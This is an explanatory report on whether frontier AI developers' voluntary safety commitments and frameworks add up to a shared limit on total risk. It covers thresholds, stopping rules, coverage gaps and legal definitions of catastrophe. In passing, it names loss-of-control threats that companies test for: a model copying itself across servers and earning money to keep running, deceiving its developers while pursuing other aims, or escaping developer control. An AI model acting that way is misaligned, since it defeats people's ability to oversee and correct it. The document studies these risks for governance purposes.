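# Do voluntary frontier AI safety commitments add up to a shared safety goal?

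## What AI developers have promised and what the promises are meant to achieve

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, build general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available. General-purpose models can do many kinds of task, from writing computer code to answering scientific questions. Since 2023, these companies and others have publicly promised to keep their most capable models from causing severe harm. Most of these promises are voluntary commitments, which means that no law requires the company to make them. Each developer writes its own detailed rules, judges for itself whether it has kept them, and can change them.

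The promises are meant to keep society's total risk from advanced AI at an acceptable level, which no developer can do alone. Nobody has put a number on that level or divided it among the developers, so it is unclear whether the separate promises are enough to meet it.

### The dangers at issue

Four dangers recur in the promises. A model might help someone make a biological or chemical weapon that they could not have made alone. It might automate or strengthen cyberattacks, for instance on critical infrastructure. It might do AI research as well as a human expert and so speed up AI development. And people might lose control of a model that acts on its own. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, describes two forms of this last danger that some companies look for: a model that can copy itself across servers and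 earn the money to keep running, and a model that deceives its developers while it pursues other aims.

The evidence for these dangers is uneven. AI-assisted cyberattacks have already begun to cause harm. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that more than 100 experts helped guide, reported that criminals and state-associated groups use AI tools in their operations, though the evidence comes largely from AI companies' own security analyses. The evidence on biological weapons comes mostly from tests. Automated AI research is hard to tie to any single kind of damage, and *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) treats it as something that could worsen other dangers, including loss of control and the concentration of power.

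### What a safety framework contains

A safety framework is a published document in which a developer states which dangers it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's the Frontier Safety Framework. METR introduced the idea in 2023, and the first company piloted it that September. By December 2025, METR had counted twelve companies with a framework. Laws such as California's Senate Bill 53 have since begun to require large developers to have one, but developers still choose most of what goes into it.

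The core of a framework is a conditional promise. The company describes how a model could lead to severe harm and uses this to set a capability threshold, an ability that triggers stronger safeguards. It tests its models before release, and often during training, and tries to draw out everything they can do so that it doesn't underestimate them. If a model reaches the threshold, the company applies safeguards such as limits on access, monitoring of users' requests, or better protection against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. If the safeguards are not good enough, the company holds back the release, and under some frameworks it also stops development.

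OpenAI's rules on biological and chemical weapons, for example, tie safeguards to what a model can do. A model reaches the level "High" when it gives real help to a novice with basic technical training who wants to create a known threat. OpenAI then promises not to release the model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A model reaches the next level, "Critical", when it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could do all the engineering work without a human. At that level OpenAI requires safeguards during development too, whether or not it plans to release the model.

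Frameworks of this kind have changed what companies do. In 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each released models under stronger protection because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help someone make a biological weapon. The *International AI Safety Report, Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) lists the added protections as tighter security, deployment controls and real-time monitoring. It also reports that developers lack a clear method for deciding how much risk is acceptable and for linking capabilities to that level of risk, which makes it harder to tell whether their promises add up to a shared goal. Many frameworks set capability thresholds, which describe what a model can do, but do not state a risk threshold, which would limit the likelihood and severity of harm. Readers therefore have to infer from a company's safeguards how much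 harm it was willing to accept.

### From the White House to Seoul

AI developers made their first joint promises in July 2023, when the Biden administration secured commitments from seven US companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight promises. The companies would have insiders and outsiders attack their models to find dangerous behaviour, a practice known as red-teaming, and would work towards sharing what they learned about risks with one another and with governments. They would protect unreleased model weights and reward outsiders who reported weaknesses. They would also mark AI-generated images and sound, publish reports on what their models can and cannot do, prioritise research on harms such as discrimination, and build systems that help with problems such as cancer and climate change.

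The developers promised to give "significant attention" in red-teaming to biological, chemical and radiological risks, cyber capabilities, a model's use of tools and control of physical equipment, and its ability to copy itself. Promises that mentioned particular models applied only to generative models more powerful overall than any then on the market, which excluded existing products such as GPT-4 and Claude 2.

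The preamble includes a duty to make sure that products are safe before release, but none of the eight promises specifies a test result at which a company must stop. A developer could find a dangerous ability while testing a model, publish a suitable account of it and release the model anyway without breaking any of them. Some of the commitments also called for third-party oversight without detailing who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2023).

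The White House described the commitments as only a first step towards binding obligations, and the companies intended to keep to them until regulation covered substantially the same issues. In September 2023 eight more companies joined: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) again described the commitments as a bridge to government action. That November, at a summit at Bletchley Park in England, four leading developers agreed to let a government institute test their models before release. Three of them had not yet done so by the following April, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

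### The Seoul commitments

The next joint promise, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, added a stopping rule. The governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea announced the commitments on 21 May 2024, the first day of the AI Seoul Summit. Sixteen organisations signed initially. Nine were American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, IBM and Inflection AI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai, the only Chinese company. MLex (2025) reported four more signatories on 7 February 2025: Nvidia, Magic, and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.ai.

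AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archive copy of the text, has eight numbered paragraphs. Under the first, each company assesses the risks of its frontier models before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It should consider what the model can do, where and how people will use it, how well the safeguards work and, as appropriate, the results of outside evaluators.

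Under the second paragraph, each company sets thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless the company adequately reduced them. It monitors how close its models come to those thresholds, explains how it chose them, and gives examples of situations that would count as intolerable. The company may define the thresholds by capability, estimated risk, the safeguards in place or the setting of use, but it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed them. The government of the country where the company has its headquarters may help define the thresholds.

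Under the third and fourth paragraphs, the company sets out how it will keep risk within its thresholds, and continues developing or deploying a model only if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below them. In the extreme case, it commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". This is the strongest promise in the document, and it takes effect only after the company has set a threshold, found that its own model exceeds it, and concluded that no available safeguard brings the risk back below it.

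The remaining paragraphs commit each company to improve its methods, assign staff and resources to the task, and be open about how it carries out its other commitments. It may withhold details from the public that would increase risk, or that would reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the public benefit, but it should still share more with trusted actors such as its home government.

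To show that it had done all this, each signatory was to publish a safety framework by the AI summit in France, which opened on 10 February 2025. The companies reserved the right to change their approach as the science developed, provided they explained the change publicly.

### What the Seoul text leaves open

All signatories accepted the same duties, but each sets its own thresholds, so two companies can accept very different levels of danger and both comply. The thresholds also apply to each model or system separately. If every signatory keeps every model just under its own threshold, all of them have kept the promise, but the combined risk still grows with each model they release. The text sets no limit on that combined risk. It also doesn't divide the work among the signatories; the same paragraphs apply to Google and to a start-up.

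The text also doesn't appoint anyone to check that companies keep their commitments. Under its last paragraph, companies explain how, "if at all", governments, academics and others take part in assessing risks and checking adherence. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes this arrangement as self-referential, since the laboratories define safety, measure themselves against their own definition and interpret the result. The criticism is fair about formal authority, but it understates the value of publication, because a company that has to explain its thresholds gives outsiders something definite to criticise.

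Governments intended to supply part of what was missing by developing shared risk thresholds for frontier AI. At the end of the Seoul summit, 27 nations and the European Union, but not China, adopted a statement with this ambition and aimed to have proposals ready for the summit in France, according to the law firm Freshfields. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) reports that in January 2026 there was still no single authoritative and universally accepted set of thresholds.

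Some supporters of the commitments expected something more modest from them than a shared safety goal. In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), Ben Garfinkel of the Centre for the Governance of AI expected them to speed up shared standards and help the public judge individual companies, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio said that other regulatory measures would have to accompany them. On this view, the promises prepare the way for later rules. But developers have also said that safety depends on what other companies do. Anterola and colleagues quote Anthropic's description of it as "a collective action problem", and Google DeepMind's statement that its framework protects society effectively only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection. So although the commitments set no overall safety goal, judging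 them against one applies a standard that at least two leading developers already recognise.

People also disagree about whether companies will keep voluntary promises. The Center for AI Safety's *Voluntary Commitments are Insufficient* argued after the Seoul summit that companies can break such promises without serious repercussions and that the pressure for profit will erode them. A reader with experience of other industries replied in a comment that a company that breaks its promises looks untrustworthy to regulators and its own staff, and may face liability for misleading customers or shareholders. The reader added that procedures inside a large organisation are hard to dismantle once they exist. These are reasons for a developer to keep its promises, but they don't give it a reason to promise enough.

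### The aggregation gap

The shared goal is the level to which the commitments are supposed to limit total risk from all developers. The aggregation gap is the difference between the total risk that remains under the commitments and that goal. A natural unit for both is expected harm, which is the number of attempts to cause harm, times the chance that one succeeds, times the harm each success does. The commitments are sufficient if the remaining risk is at or below the goal. Any excess can have four sources.

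- The ambition gap is the part that would remain if every promise were kept. With invented figures, if society accepts an expected 100 deaths a year and twelve developers each keep a promise to stay below 20, the total could still exceed 200.
- The coverage gap comes from developers, models or risks that no promise covers. Anthropic's framework of February 2026, for example, has no threshold for cyberattack, as Anterola and colleagues note, although the company still tests for the danger.
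- The conditionality gap comes from promises that a developer may relax when rivals do less. OpenAI, for example, takes account of marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what exists already, and a dangerous model adds less once a rival has released a similar one.
- The delivery gap comes from promises that developers break, or whose keeping no outsider can check. Eight of the twenty Seoul signatories, for example, had published no safety framework by the count in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

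To avoid counting the same harm twice, the ambition gap includes only risks that some promise covers, and is calculated as if developers fully keep those promises. The gap can be negative if the promises are stricter than the goal requires, which would leave room for a few uncovered models or failures before the total passed the goal. Promises that only just meet the goal would leave no such room.

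To measure the gap between developers' commitments and a shared safety goal, an assessor first has to state the goal precisely enough to test it. The assessor then lists what each developer has promised and which developers have promised nothing. Because the developers' thresholds use different terms, the assessor has to convert them into one measure of risk before adding the risks together. The assessor then corrects the total, first for promises that depend on what rivals do, and then for promises that are broken or that outsiders can't check. Once the size and causes of the gap are known, the assessor can examine ways to close it. Developers could partly close it themselves through joint review, pledges to match one another's safeguards, and common standards. Outside checks and law could do more. The most recent attempt at outside checks, a White House accord on internal controls and audits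 that six companies signed in September 2026, is also voluntary (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Finally, the assessor judges whether the commitments, with or without these additions, reach the goal.

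## Stating the shared goal so that it can be tested

An assessor can add up the risk that remains under developers' promises, but can judge the total too high only if someone has stated a limit. Neither the White House commitments nor the Seoul commitments state one. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reports that ministers at Seoul planned to identify shared thresholds at which the risk from a model "would be severe absent appropriate mitigations". Such thresholds would show when a model needs safeguards, but not how much risk may remain once the safeguards are in place or how much risk all models together may pose.

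The assessor therefore has to choose one of the goals that researchers, legislators and one developer have proposed, or write a new one.

### What a goal has to specify

A goal can limit absolute risk, which is all the risk that models pose, or only marginal risk, which is the increase they cause over a baseline. For dangers older than AI, such as cyberattacks, Koessler and colleagues would usually limit the increase. They would state it in absolute numbers, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. Choosing the baseline is difficult. If each company includes its rivals' models in the baseline, each can behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

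The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes "risk creep", in which many models can each add too little risk to cross a limit but together raise the total a great deal. Suppose ten developers release models one after another, and each model adds 3 expected deaths a year to the risk from the earlier ones. If the limit is 5 expected deaths a year per model, measured against the latest rival, every release passes. Together, though, the ten models add 30 expected deaths a year compared with a world without them.

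A shared goal therefore needs one baseline for everybody. The Forum notes that a fixed baseline, such as the world in 2023, ignores changes in the threat that have nothing to do with AI. An assessor can avoid this by comparing each year with an estimate of the same year without frontier models. Nobody can observe a year without those models, but a developer who claims that its model adds little risk relies on a similar comparison. The Forum also warns that a fixed standard could hold back careful developers while others go ahead with weaker safeguards. That isn't a reason to change the goal, though it may explain why a developer would miss it.

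The goal also needs a time period. A yearly limit caps the total risk from all models, whereas the Seoul text sets limits on single models. Koessler and colleagues suggest that 12 months might suit AI companies' business cycle, but they note that a biological weapon may take several years to develop, in which case the attack would fall outside the count. An assessor can avoid this by counting all the harm expected from what developers release or run during the year, including harm that would occur later.

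The fewer dangers a limit covers, the stricter it has to be. US rules for rocket launches once set a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers: explosive debris, toxic release and blast. A single limit of 100 in a million for all three later replaced them, leaving the total about the same. Either form works because someone chose the total. AI developers have set limits for individual dangers without choosing a total for those limits to add up to.

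Koessler and colleagues think the limit may have to cover harm anywhere, because people use frontier models all over the world and a cyberattack can strike any connected system. They suggest that it could include harm to users and harm caused by malicious users, but leave out indirect effects, such as jobs lost to AI.

Regulators in other industries often set one limit on the risk to any single person and another on the chance that one event kills many people. Expected harm alone does not capture this distinction, because a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of an event that kills 100,000 people has the same expected harm as 100 separate deaths every year. People who fear the single disaster more will also want a limit on the likelihood of very large events.

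Finally, the goal can be stated as a number or as a standard that a written argument has to meet. A number is easier to compare with a sum. A standard allows for evidence that nobody knows how to quantify, but somebody has to judge whether the argument is good enough.

### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

Koessler and colleagues favour stating the acceptable risk directly. Their example is a rule that the likelihood of cybercriminals using an AI system to cause a given amount of damage must not rise by more than a set number of percentage points. A capability threshold would instead specify the hacking skill in a model that triggers safeguards. That skill is only a rough guide to the risk, which also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, how able they are, and how well society has prepared.

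The three researchers would use the two kinds of threshold together. A regulator or company first sets the risk threshold. It then builds a risk model, which traces the steps from an AI system's ability to a harm. For instance, the system might give advice on biology that helps a terrorist group acquire a weapon and kill people. The regulator or company uses the risk model to work out the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the risk threshold, and which safeguards would bring the risk back down. That level becomes the capability threshold, and the company relies mainly on it when deciding whether to release an AI model. In 2024 the researchers found that companies seemed to ask mostly whether an ability could lead to large-scale harm, and seldom how likely that harm was.

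Their main argument for risk thresholds is that the public bears much of the harm from a dangerous model, and a risk threshold applies directly to that harm. Risk thresholds also make different dangers comparable, since deaths or dollars can measure the damage from both cyberattacks and biological weapons. A company that sets a separate capability threshold for each danger may accept far more risk from one than from the other. Fixing a risk limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide, after seeing an estimate, that the risk was acceptable all along. The company still chooses how to stay within the limit, so it can look for better or cheaper safeguards.

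One objection is that general-purpose models have countless effects, many of which a developer could not foresee or prevent. Koessler and colleagues answer that regulators would need to specify which effects count, much as courts do when they decide who is liable for an accident. They also concede that a limit gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. Regulators could check the figures, or companies could ask separate assessors about each stage of an attack, from the idea through acquisition to release, so that no single assessor produces the final number.

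### Whether anyone can apply a risk threshold yet

The objection that matters most to developers is that risk thresholds are "currently challenging to implement", as the Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) puts it. Aviation regulators can limit the chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour because they have records of past failures and understand how aircraft fail. Frontier AI has little such history, may fail in unprecedented ways, and interacts with society in ways that are hard to model. The Forum therefore regards capability thresholds as an effective compromise, although it accepts that risk thresholds could offer a more direct basis for decisions once there are robust ways to estimate risk.

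Koessler and colleagues largely agree about the evidence. They add that companies know what models can do and how people use them, while governments have intelligence about likely attackers, so neither can make a good estimate alone. For now, they want risk thresholds to inform release decisions but not determine them.

Setting a capability threshold still requires a judgement about risk. The Forum defines these thresholds as abilities at which models "may pose unacceptable levels of risk to society", so a company can't set one without some idea of what level is unacceptable. A company that states only the capability has made that judgement without disclosing it.

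The objection also has less force against an assessor than against a company that must decide whether to release a model. Suppose the goal is at most 100 expected deaths a year from all frontier models. If the assessor's estimate runs from 500 to 5,000, it is very imprecise but still shows that the commitments fall short. If it runs from 20 to 2,000, the assessor can't tell whether they meet the goal and should say so. Poor estimates are a good reason not to let one figure decide a release, but they don't prevent anyone from stating the goal.

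### Intolerable outcomes and the legal line

Another way to state the goal is to list the outcomes that society should never tolerate. A shared list would replace each company's own idea of what is "intolerable" under the Seoul commitments. It could cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that act on their own, and extend to deception, mass manipulation, discrimination and economic disruption. Its supporters would rather set rough thresholds early than perfect ones after the harm has begun.

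The Frontier Model Forum describes a version that Meta uses, in which the company names the outcomes and how someone could use a model to cause them. It then tests whether the model could "uniquely enable" one of them. This gives testers something concrete to look for, but as a goal for society it doesn't specify how likely an outcome may be. If "intolerable" means that the chance must be zero, no developer could show that it had complied. If some chance is acceptable, the list has to include that limit. The word "uniquely" also raises the baseline problem again, because two similar models can each make the other look unnecessary to an attack.

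The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) sets numerical thresholds for severity. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the incidents include help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks or serious crimes without "meaningful human oversight", and a model's escape from its developer's control. The definition excludes risks from publicly accessible information and from lawful activity by the federal government.

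New York has since adopted the same definition. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the state replaced an earlier term in its RAISE Act with California's "catastrophic risk". Because two states use it, this is the most widely shared of the candidate definitions. It also has legal consequences. For example, Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the New York law bars developers from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

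The definition specifies which incidents count but not how often society will accept them, because any "foreseeable and material" chance qualifies, whether it is one in ten or one in ten thousand. It also leaves out harm spread across many smaller incidents. A hundred separate attacks that each injure 20 people would injure 2,000 in total without any single attack meeting the threshold.

The threshold of 50 is partly a drafting choice. An earlier version of the bill set it at more than 100 people, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. The UK's National Risk Register, which the Frontier Model Forum cites, calls an event catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people or causes tens of billions of pounds of damage. An assessor could use any of these thresholds, but would also have to specify an acceptable likelihood.

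### "Reliably low" risk and a "strong argument"

Anthropic comes closest of any developer to stating a goal for everyone. In the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July, it recommends what the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risks "reliably low". It separates these recommendations from its own plans and says it can't commit to following them alone.

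The recommendations depend on the strength of developers' arguments. If a model could significantly help people with a basic technical background to make and use known chemical or biological weapons, for example, its developer should make "a strong argument", covering both users and anyone who steals the model, that individuals and fairly small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. Anthropic expects such an argument to require restrictions on the model's answers or quick detection of misuse, evidence that users can't easily get round these measures, and precautions against theft.

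This approach suits a field where evaluators keep changing their tests. An earlier edition of the policy listed the controls required at each level of capability, and Anthropic says such lists proved too rigid. But the company acknowledges that a flexible approach may leave developers with very different ideas of a good risk assessment. It suggests that third parties decide which arguments are adequate.

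Even with a fair judge, the standard has a gap, because the goal is to keep the whole industry's risk low but each developer makes the argument only about its own models. Ten developers could each show truthfully that they had not made an attack significantly more likely, while an attacker with access to all ten developers' models had a much better chance of succeeding. To close the gap, somebody would have to make the argument for the industry as a whole, or limit how much risk each developer may add.

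Anthropic also uses the term "catastrophe" differently, reserving it for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems, and it declines to adopt a statutory definition for its policy. An attack that killed 60 people would exceed California's threshold but be far less severe than those examples. Two assessors who agree on the facts can therefore reach opposite conclusions if one tests the commitments against the statute and the other tests them against Anthropic's aim.

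### Who should decide how much risk is acceptable

Koessler and colleagues argue that regulators should ideally set the acceptable level of risk, because they have more legitimacy than companies and better incentives when the harm falls on outsiders. The Frontier Model Forum similarly says that developers can explain their thresholds, but that the final decision about risks and benefits requires public discussion and a way to represent collective priorities. So a goal that developers set for themselves lacks authority by their own industry body's account. Until somebody else sets that level, companies decide it every time they release a model.

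Other industries would give a regulator only partial guidance. Koessler and colleagues describe three usual ways to set an acceptable level of risk: look at the risks people already accept in activities such as driving, copy another industry, or weigh costs against benefits. Many regulators have copied a limit of one in a million a year on a single person's risk of death. But the acceptable likelihood of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion a year, depending on the industry and country.

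The three researchers think a regulator may have to assess AI's benefits from scratch, because they may have no parallel in other industries. Maritime regulators have used company revenue as a measure of benefit, but revenue may not reflect the value of a scientific advance. The regulator would also have to decide how much developers should spend to reduce risk, and how cautious to be when every estimate is uncertain. A larger margin of safety makes sense where the harm is irreversible.

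### What experiments with an uncertain threshold show

A precise goal might also help developers cooperate. Economists have tested a related idea for climate change, where countries share a danger that may strike once their total emissions pass some threshold. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) had 500 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany play a game in groups of ten.

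Each student received €11 to buy poker chips for a common pool. They could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each. Every chip in the pool paid each member of the group €0.05. If the pool fell short of a threshold, every member lost €15. Students also received €20 that they couldn't spend on chips, so that nobody would lose their own money. With the threshold at 150 chips, an equal share was 15 chips and cost €6.

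The students first proposed a target for the group and pledged an amount, knowing that neither would bind them. After seeing one another's pledges, they chose what to give. In one version they knew the threshold was 150. In the other four they knew only a range around 150, and a computer drew the exact number after they had paid. In every version, the group as a whole did best by giving enough to be certain of safety.

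Each student's incentives depended on the width of the range. Suppose everyone is giving enough to be safe, and one student considers keeping a €1 chip. Keeping it would save the student €0.95, because they would lose a €0.05 return. If the range is 10 chips wide, the missing chip raises the chance of catastrophe by 10 percentage points. That costs the student an expected €1.50, so they are better off giving the chip. If the range is 20 chips wide, the expected cost falls to €0.75, which is less than the saving. The student does better by keeping the chip once the range is wider than 15.8 chips.

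| Threshold | Outcome in the ten groups | Students who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150, known | Eight avoided catastrophe | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | Four avoided it for certain; six had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | None avoided it | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | None avoided it | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | One lowered the chance of catastrophe by 7% | 18% |

Cooperation collapsed between the second and third versions, where the theory predicted it would. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012) reports an earlier experiment by the same economists, in which uncertainty about the size of the loss mattered much less. People cooperated when they knew where the danger began, even if they didn't know exactly how bad it would be.

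These results don't show that a numerical limit would make AI developers cooperate. In the game, passing the threshold automatically cost every player €15. People choose a social limit on AI risk, and a developer that helps push total risk over it loses nothing unless someone imposes a penalty. Agreeing on 100 deaths a year also wouldn't reveal where a real catastrophe begins, and the risk from AI may rise gradually without a sharp threshold. The players were also identical and bore the whole loss themselves, whereas developers differ in size and much of the harm would fall on other people.

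The experiments give a reason to treat pledges with caution when nobody knows how much is enough, but they don't imply that a vague goal is worthless. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reports that, in the wider research, groups cooperate more with an uncertain threshold than with none. Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that when the uncertainty is large, players need a means of enforcement, such as the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. For AI, then, a stated number would influence developers mainly if missing it had consequences.

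### Signs of a badly stated goal

An assessor can easily spot several faults that a proposed goal might have by applying it to an imagined year. In this year, criminals use models from three developers in three separate attacks, each of which kills 40 people and injures nobody else.

- The 120 deaths have no bearing on the goal, because it counts only single incidents above a certain size.
- Each developer can show that it stayed within its own limit, and nobody is responsible for the total.
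- The third developer's model counts as harmless because the first two had already made such attacks possible.
- Two competent assessors who agree on all the facts disagree about whether the industry met the goal, and no one has the authority to settle the matter.
- The developers can raise the acceptable level after they have seen the result.
- The verdict depends only on what happened that year. A year with 120 deaths can occur even when the expected number is 50, and a year with none can follow from luck. For rare disasters, a goal has to limit the estimated risk and treat actual incidents as evidence about it.

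## Listing what each developer has promised, and who has promised nothing

After stating a goal, an assessor lists what developers have promised. Safety frameworks mix firm promises with background, descriptions of current practice and hopes for the future, so the assessor has to pick out the sentences that commit the company to something.

### Reading a framework promise by promise

For each promise, the assessor records what triggers it, what the company then has to do, which models it covers, which words leave the company room to do less, and who can change it.

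In the July 2026 version of its policy, for example, Anthropic promises outside review of some of the Risk Reports it publishes, which describe the dangers of its models and its safeguards against them. The promise applies when a report covers a "highly capable" model and Anthropic has cut so much from the public version that readers can't judge its conclusions. A model is highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress has doubled, plausibly because of automated research. For such a report, Anthropic has to give at least one outside reviewer a copy with only legally necessary cuts, and ask for public comments within 30 days.

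Anthropic's reports cover every model that the public can use. They also cover models that only the company uses, if these pose much greater risks from sabotage or automated research than the models in earlier reports. Anthropic's discretion is mostly over whether the commitment is triggered, because it decides whether a model is highly capable. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes to it. The board approves the changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body.

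This promise is firm but narrow. The review is mandatory once the trigger occurs, and the trust can ask for one earlier. But a model could do much of the company's research without triggering the review.

Frameworks differ in how they treat models that a company uses but doesn't release. According to the extracts METR collected, OpenAI's framework covers agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) that it uses only internally, if they substantially advance the frontier of capability. Google DeepMind reviews its safeguards against misuse before an external release and, for models that could speed up AI research, also before large-scale internal use. G42 describes its protections against misuse as measures for products it deploys externally, so they don't cover a model that stays inside the company.

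The assessor should read words such as "may", "appropriate" and "sufficiently" carefully, because they can leave the judgment to the company. Google DeepMind considers the risk of a dangerous model being stolen acceptable if the model's security meets a recommended level, or if "we otherwise assess that the level of security applied is adequate". The second condition means the company doesn't have to meet the recommended level. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision on release and can accept any remaining risk. The assessor should record the least a company could do without breaking its promise, because it hasn't committed to anything more.

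All twelve frameworks in METR's comparison include provisions for revision. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026, and it explains most of the changes in its version history (Anthropic, 2026). Each entry in the assessor's list therefore needs a version number and a date.

### Outcomes, actions, procedures and aspirations

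An outcome promise limits the risk that remains. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, prohibits releasing "High" models until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. An action promise commits the company to a particular measure. Anthropic has promised to keep its filters against chemical and biological weapons at least as robust as the first ones it built for that purpose. A procedural promise covers how the company decides, checks or reports. Anthropic's promise to publish a Risk Report every three to six months is one example. An aspiration is a goal that the company may miss without breaking its word. Anthropic describes the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap this way, calling them "not hard commitments".

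An assessor can compare an outcome promise directly with the shared goal if the company says how much risk it will accept. OpenAI leaves this unclear because it doesn't define "sufficiently". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, from the newsletter ailabwatch, calls the 2025 version clearly better than its predecessor but not much of a commitment, because the sections on safeguards generally don't state how much assurance the safeguards must provide.

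For an action promise, the assessor has to estimate how well the measure works, because a company can maintain a filter as promised while attackers learn to evade it. Procedures lower risk only if they change decisions. Anthropic's policy requires it to acknowledge significant risks when it sees them, so it could publish every Risk Report on time and still report in each that its models pose such risks. Aspirations count once the company has achieved them. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that it had launched the ambitious security research projects on its roadmap, and replaced that goal with more detailed ones.

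Some statements look like promises of outcomes but commit the company to less. Anthropic's statement about known chemical and biological weapons is an aspiration, because the company expects to continuously meet the standard it recommends for the industry but says it can't guarantee this against attackers who keep adapting. Its May 2025 policy was stronger in form. In it, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would "keep risks below acceptable levels".

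Anthropic's current plans can also fall short of what it recommends for the industry. For models that could stand in for the rare experts needed to design new biological weapons, it recommends safeguards that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to defeat reliably. Anthropic itself plans to apply protections at least as strong as its existing ones to a wider range of uses, and to send policymakers proposals for detecting and responding to such threats. So by its own judgement, safety at that level probably requires more than it promises to do alone.

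### Thresholds and stopping rules in twelve frameworks

In December 2025, METR compared the twelve published frameworks by checking which of nine elements each one contained. Nine frameworks set capability thresholds, all but those of Cohere, Naver and NVIDIA. Nine stated conditions for halting deployment, and eight stated conditions for halting development. Only six frameworks had all three of these elements: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. Cohere's had none of the three. All twelve described some safeguards for deployed models and some form of accountability.

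These counts record whether a clause exists. The clauses that METR quotes vary greatly in strength.

| Company | What triggers the promise | What the company then does |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | A model reaches a critical capability, and safeguards can't adequately reduce the risk | Withholds the model until it has added safeguards |
| G42 | The company can't achieve a required level of protection | Restricts deployment or pauses capability development, depending on which protection is missing |
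| Microsoft | The company identifies a risk that it can't sufficiently reduce | Pauses development and deployment |
| NVIDIA | The company considers a pause "necessary" | Uses its mechanisms for pausing development |
| OpenAI | A model reaches the "Critical" level | Halts development until it has specified adequate safeguards |
| xAI | A model answers at least 1 in 20 restricted questions on biology and chemistry | Treats the model as failing its standard for deployment |

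NVIDIA's clause commits it to very little, because no particular event requires a pause, but its framework still counts as one of the eight that set conditions for halting development. xAI's clause is the easiest to test, although an outsider would need the internal set of questions that the company developed with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. The test measures how often the model answers those questions, which is weak evidence of how much harm the answers could do.

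Magic, a smaller developer of coding models, had postponed most of its promises. It promised to write a full set of safeguards and tests for dangerous capabilities once its models scored above 50% on a programming test called LiveCodeBench, and to halt development if the capability tests weren't ready by then. Magic therefore has a stopping rule, but an assessor can't yet estimate how much risk its safeguards would allow because they haven't been written.

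### Scoring the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) went further and scored what the twelve frameworks promised. The researchers worked at SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management. They used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, grouped under four equally weighted headings. Risk identification covers which dangers a company looks for, and risk analysis covers how much risk it accepts and how it measures that risk. Risk treatment covers safeguards, and risk governance covers who decides and who checks.

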